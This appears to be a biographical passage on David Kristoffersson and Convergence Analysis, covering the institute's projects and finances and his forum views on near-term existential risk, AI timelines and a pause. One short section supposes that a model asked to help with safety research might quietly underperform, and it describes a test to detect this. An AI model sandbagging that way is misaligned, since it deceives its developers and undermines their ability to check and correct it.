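The institute's largest project in early 2025 was the AGI Social Contract, which looked for ways to share wealth and provide economic security if AI replaced much human work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. Cheng, who led the project, introduced it that April. *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* (Cheng, 2025) names contributors including the economist Anton Korinek, researchers from Google DeepMind, and Bullock, whose affiliation is given as ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), a policy advocacy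 group, rather than Convergence.

Cheng also supervised new researchers. FIG's *AI Policy*, a list of projects for part-time research fellows, includes one for which Cheng, at Convergence, is recruiting people to design economic policies for a world with AGI. Cheng has guided thirty fellows in similar research. Convergence separately supervised a small group of junior researchers on AI and international security. The institute was therefore doing some of the training that Kristoffersson had helped to organise at the first AI Safety Camp, but with closer supervision.

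Cheng then left Convergence. A later profile describes him as a former member who is now director of research at the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that wants everyone to share in the economic benefits of advanced AI. *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, gives the same job title. Cheng still leads the AGI Social Contract, so Convergence appears to have lost both its governance lead and the leadership of its largest project. The March 2025 count of nine staff is therefore probably out of date.

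Convergence itself survived the June deadline, at least legally. Its California charity registration was current in mid-July 2025, and a June 2026 copy of Kristoffersson's EA Forum profile still describes him as "CEO of Convergence". Neither shows how much money it found or how many people still work there, and the 2024 tax return covers only the period before the shortage.

Convergence also offers fiscal sponsorship to new projects. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists a fee of about 7% of a project's spending and a minimum budget of $100,000 a year. Convergence would hold the grants, pay the team, keep the books and file the returns, while the project's leaders would do the research and find the funding. Applicants get an answer within two weeks of a first call. Convergence's past and present projects also include a research partnership with a team in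 Oxford.

The service uses administrative experience that Convergence already has, but its fees could hardly fund the institute. A project of the minimum size would bring in $7,000 a year, and Convergence would need to host projects spending $12.5 million to cover its 2025 budget from fees alone. Neither of the projects Convergence hosted in 2024 spent enough that year to meet the new minimum.

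## His public views on AI risk and on the field

Kristoffersson has written few long pieces about his own views, so most of the evidence for them is in short posts and comments on the EA Forum.

### Existential risk as a near-term concern

His fullest argument is in *The 'far future' is not just the far future* (Kristoffersson, 2020), posted on 16 January 2020. Effective altruists often justified work on existential risk with the longtermist argument about future lives. Nick Bostrom had estimated that each century of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies loses about 10^38 potential lives. Kristoffersson thought the longtermist argument was very important, but that the case for reducing existential risk did not depend on it.

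He started from the belief, which he called widely held among people working on existential risk, that a great technological transformation is likely in the next 50 years. He knew of no survey of that community, so he cited a 2017 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and Paul Christiano's estimate of a roughly 35% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 20 years. These figures make a transformation within 50 years only somewhat more likely than not, but a substantial chance is enough for the argument.

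He wrote that such a transformation would bring flourishing, existential catastrophe or some other large change. This is hard to dispute, because "some other large change" covers nearly every other outcome. The urgency comes from the probability of catastrophe, which the post doesn't give.

He then argued that most people now alive would live through it. The median age in the world was 29.6 and life expectancy at birth was 72.2 years, so the average person would still be alive 40 years later. The argument is weaker for 50 years, since someone of median age would then be almost 80. Kristoffersson expected better medicine to raise life expectancy and thought treatments for ageing might add decades.

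He concluded that existential risk is a near-term concern as well as a long-term one. He wanted people to stop calling their work "far future" unless nearly all the events it would affect were more than 50 years away.

He returned to the argument on 23 May 2025. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) had announced that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, would concentrate on AGI. A commenter objected that prioritising existential risk seems to require longtermism, and possibly "fanatical" views, on which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a near-certain ordinary one. Kristoffersson called this "clearly incorrect" and wrote that prioritising existential risk "merely requires thinking the risk of existential catastrophe is close enough in time". He explained that 50 years had been a deliberately conservative figure, and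 that he himself might have used 20 to 30 years in 2020 and might use 10 in 2025.

If the transformation comes within 10 years, the great majority of people now alive would see it, so the point about lifespans becomes easy to defend. But trying to prevent a near-term catastrophe could still be a poor use of money if the catastrophe is very unlikely or if nobody can do much about it.

### What a small cut in risk is worth to people alive now

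The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that $25 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk, lowering it from 10% to 9.9%. The expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × 0.10 × 0.01 = 8 million,

at a cost of $3,125 each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that its best charities also save a life for a few thousand dollars.

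Kristoffersson has discussed the 10% figure. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had estimated a chance of around 90% that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by longtermists. Kristoffersson replied that the remaining 10% sounded like "a problem of catastrophic proportions". The $25 billion figure comes from *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post that assumes this cost for removing 1% of the risk from biological threats and applies it to nuclear war as well. Nobody has measured either number for AI, and the result is very sensitive to both.

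| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 8 million | $3,125 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | $31,250 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 800,000 | $31,250 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | $312,500 |

Commenters under the 2020 post disagreed about whether work on existential risk or global health does more for people alive today. MichaelStJules argued that someone who cares only about existing people has a much stronger case for global health, because randomised trials support its best programmes, while estimates for existential risk depend on subjective judgements about both the danger and the effect of the work. Denkenberger cited two analyses in which AI safety and emergency food supplies saved present lives more cheaply than global health did, even allowing for uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

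Michael Aird quoted an estimate by Gregory Lewis of about $10,000 per year of life saved, which Lewis considered worse than the best global health programmes but better than extra healthcare spending in rich countries. If each death means about 40 lost years of life, the top row of the table comes to roughly $80 per year of life and the bottom row to $7,800, so Lewis's estimate was a little more pessimistic than the bottom row. A commenter under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* thought that AI safety would save the lives of people alive today more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but only for about the first $3 billion spent.

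Kristoffersson's argument therefore works well against the claim that only longtermists have reason to care about existential risk. The 2025 commenter's claim was narrower. It was about whether existential risk is a better use of altruistic money than global health and animal welfare, which depends on the size of the risk and the effect of the work as much as on the date. Apparently in the same thread, Kristoffersson wrote that factory farming should take priority only if animals have moral weight "not too far from that of humans" and if their suffering matters more than improving humanity's chances of survival. The condition about moral weight is probably too strict, because there are so many farmed animals that a much smaller weight for each could still add up.

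The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the inputs. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said he didn't think existential risk was very high or that the work funders support was particularly effective. If he is right, the bottom of the table is closer to the truth than the top, and anyone who counts only present people has little reason to prefer AI safety to malaria prevention.

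Thorstad's academic criticism of longtermism is less of a problem for Kristoffersson. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that longtermists overvalue their work because they look at risk over humanity's whole future instead of one period, ignore background risk from other causes, and neglect how populations actually grow and shrink. Background risk matters because it shortens the future that longtermists hope to save. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it would survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk completely would add only one. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, treats superintelligence as a danger that humanity faces once, and suggests that a benign system might also neutralise the other risks. Kristoffersson can stay out of this dispute because his argument counts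 people who are already alive, and a higher risk means that more of their lives are at stake.

His argument also doesn't cover every existential risk. *X-risk mitigation does actually require longtermism* points out that extinction is bad on almost any view, but that the other existential risks are defined by the loss of humanity's long-term potential. The near-term case also applies to a brutal worldwide dictatorship, which would harm people now alive, but it gives much less reason to worry about a comfortable future in which humanity never achieves most of what it could.

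### AI timelines

Despite his shorter horizon, Kristoffersson does not want more effort to go into predicting the date of AGI, at least not from most people. His clearest statement of this view is a comment of 9 April 2025 under *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025). Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI models until it is safe to proceed. She argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and that an intervention that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She thought a pause made sense whether AI progress turned out fast or slow.

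Kristoffersson liked her call for interventions that work across timelines, but he wasn't sure it implied calling one's representatives, as she recommended. He rejected the claim that "we know what we need to know". He thought the useful question was "at what times will a number of things happen", including stages of technology after AGI, and what kinds of AI will exist at each point. In his view, the right technical and political safeguards depended on the answers.

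Convergence's scenario planning starts from the idea that two forecasters who agree on the year of AGI may still need different policies because they expect different systems. If the most capable systems run only in the data centres of a few companies, governments could inspect those companies. If anyone can download an equally capable system, inspections achieve much less and defences against misuse become more important.

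Elmore replied the same day that such forecasts aren't good enough to plan with. She called current knowledge "very coarse" and saw almost no chance of steering the technology in a helpful technical direction. She thought the realistic options were to slow development and establish democratic oversight.

Others in the thread were similarly divided. Davidmanheim said that if policymakers have to prepare for mass unemployment or an existential threat, it hardly matters whether they have five years or seven. The commenter tlevin replied to Elmore that timelines help predict which US administration will make the main decisions and whether the most important models will resemble today's, which determines how useful current safety research will be. Calebp thought that even a pause campaign depends on timing, for example on whether a frightening but limited accident comes early enough for society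 to react.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples for both sides. Building an AI safety community in China takes a long time and looks more valuable if AGI is further off, while detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable if AGI is close. But many strategies are useful either way. Kristoffersson's questions therefore seem most valuable to a funder or research institute choosing between projects. Someone who already has a plan that works in most scenarios needs them less, although checking that it does requires thinking about those scenarios at least once.

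### Value learning and verification

In the same comment, Kristoffersson gave value learning as an example of how the problem had changed, saying it was "looking much easier than classic AI safety advocates thought". Value learning is the task of getting an AI system to learn what people want when nobody can write down a complete list. Early AI safety writers worried about this, and the standard illustration was a system that turns everything into paperclips. The illustration draws on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Kristoffersson didn't say why value learning looked easier, but it is probably partly because current language models, trained on human writing, can describe human preferences in detail.

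That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a system can describe human values accurately without acting on them. Kristoffersson addressed this next, writing that if people can't verify that something vastly more intelligent is acting in their interests, "then we are in peril".

If a developer asks a model to help with safety research, the model might quietly do worse work than it could. It might even do so because its training gave it something like ethical scruples about the task. A model could therefore have learned human values fairly well and still be hard to check.

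The developer could test for this by giving the model equally hard tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as ordinary work, and comparing the results. But people might not be able to design or grade such a test for a system far more capable than they are.

The example of value learning also slightly supports Elmore's view, because if early writers misjudged which problem would be hard, today's forecasts about kinds of AI may be wrong too.

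### A question about a pause

On 4 May 2025 Kristoffersson returned to Elmore's thread and asked for her response to an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. As Kristoffersson paraphrased it, pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most, while AI is improving tremendously quickly. He didn't say that he agreed with Shulman, so the comment isn't evidence that he opposes a pause.

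Elmore replied the next day that trying to time a campaign this precisely was too clever, because people need time to get used to the idea and a warning event will help only if they already see a pause as the answer to it. Another commenter, GideonF, thought a pause was very unlikely until AI became a bigger political issue, so advocacy now mainly prepares for that moment.

Will Aldred argued that winning a pause now would make later ones more likely. He quoted the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's point that US presidents tend to gain influence when they get their plans through Congress. Because this evidence is about success, it suggests that an early pause could help a later one, but it has little bearing on Shulman's worry, which includes campaigns that fail or that people later regard as false alarms.

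### Consciousness, hiring and funding

An undergraduate asked on the forum whether consciousness research could contribute to AI safety. In an undated reply, probably from 2024, Kristoffersson called consciousness "a bit of a trap subject" because it bundles together several hard questions. He suggested working on narrower ones, including subjective experience, self-awareness, the integration of sensory information, and moral patienthood (having interests that matter morally). He also advised choosing a specific purpose for the research. He considered AI strategy and governance the most valuable direct work on AI risk, so he thought consciousness research could matter if it clearly informed them.

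The advice is useful because an AI system could have a detailed model of itself without experiencing anything. But the topics overlap, since many people think moral patienthood depends on subjective experience. A researcher who chooses to study moral patienthood may therefore soon face the hardest part of the original question.

Kristoffersson described his views on hiring in two comments under gergo's *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (2025). The post argues that candidates for AI safety jobs often lack "context", meaning familiarity with the field's ideas, people and ways of talking. On 10 April 2025 Kristoffersson wrote that as a hiring manager he had made an effort to look beyond insiders. He wanted applicants to focus on impact and to take AI risk and fairly short timelines seriously, but he didn't need them to know much about the movement's language,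 people or events.

Gergo asked whether applicants wouldn't at least need to know the main concepts. On 15 April Kristoffersson answered that they should understand existential risk and the idea of fast AI development, but didn't have to know a phrase such as "takeoff speed". He thought people often use specialist language to show who belongs to a group, and that effective altruist and AI safety organisations had done "a bit too much in-group hiring". He warned job seekers that his might be a minority view.

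Others gave reasons to think he was right about the problem. Conor Barnes estimated in the same thread that over 80% of senior hires in the movement happen without a public advertisement. Kristoffersson's approach would open jobs to people from other careers, as he had come from Ericsson, but it would still exclude many who doubt that powerful AI is close. That may be sensible for a small organisation with a specific mission, but it brings in new skills more readily than new opinions about the risk.

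In an older comment, Kristoffersson worried that rejections from effective altruist organisations discourage people from getting more involved. He thought that simply being sympathetic and encouraging might do a lot of good.

In *David_Kristoffersson's Quick takes*, an undated post apparently written after May 2025, Kristoffersson suggested that funders in AI safety and governance score every application on several criteria and publish the aggregate results. A funder might report, for example, that 30% of applications fell outside its objectives, or that it would have financed another 20% with more money. He added that applicants might also be able to request some of their own scores automatically, and said he was sending the idea to a funder as well. He heads an organisation that depends on grants, so he would benefit from such information himself.

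To the objection that applicants would tailor their applications to the scores, he answered that if the criteria are good proxies for value, people who aim at them will produce better projects as well as better applications. This is too optimistic for criteria such as a convincing "theory of change", the explanation of how a project will achieve its goal, because an applicant can improve the explanation without improving the project. Publishing only the totals would reduce this problem, and funders that already record their reasons for rejection could do it easily. Donors would also learn how many good projects go unfunded.
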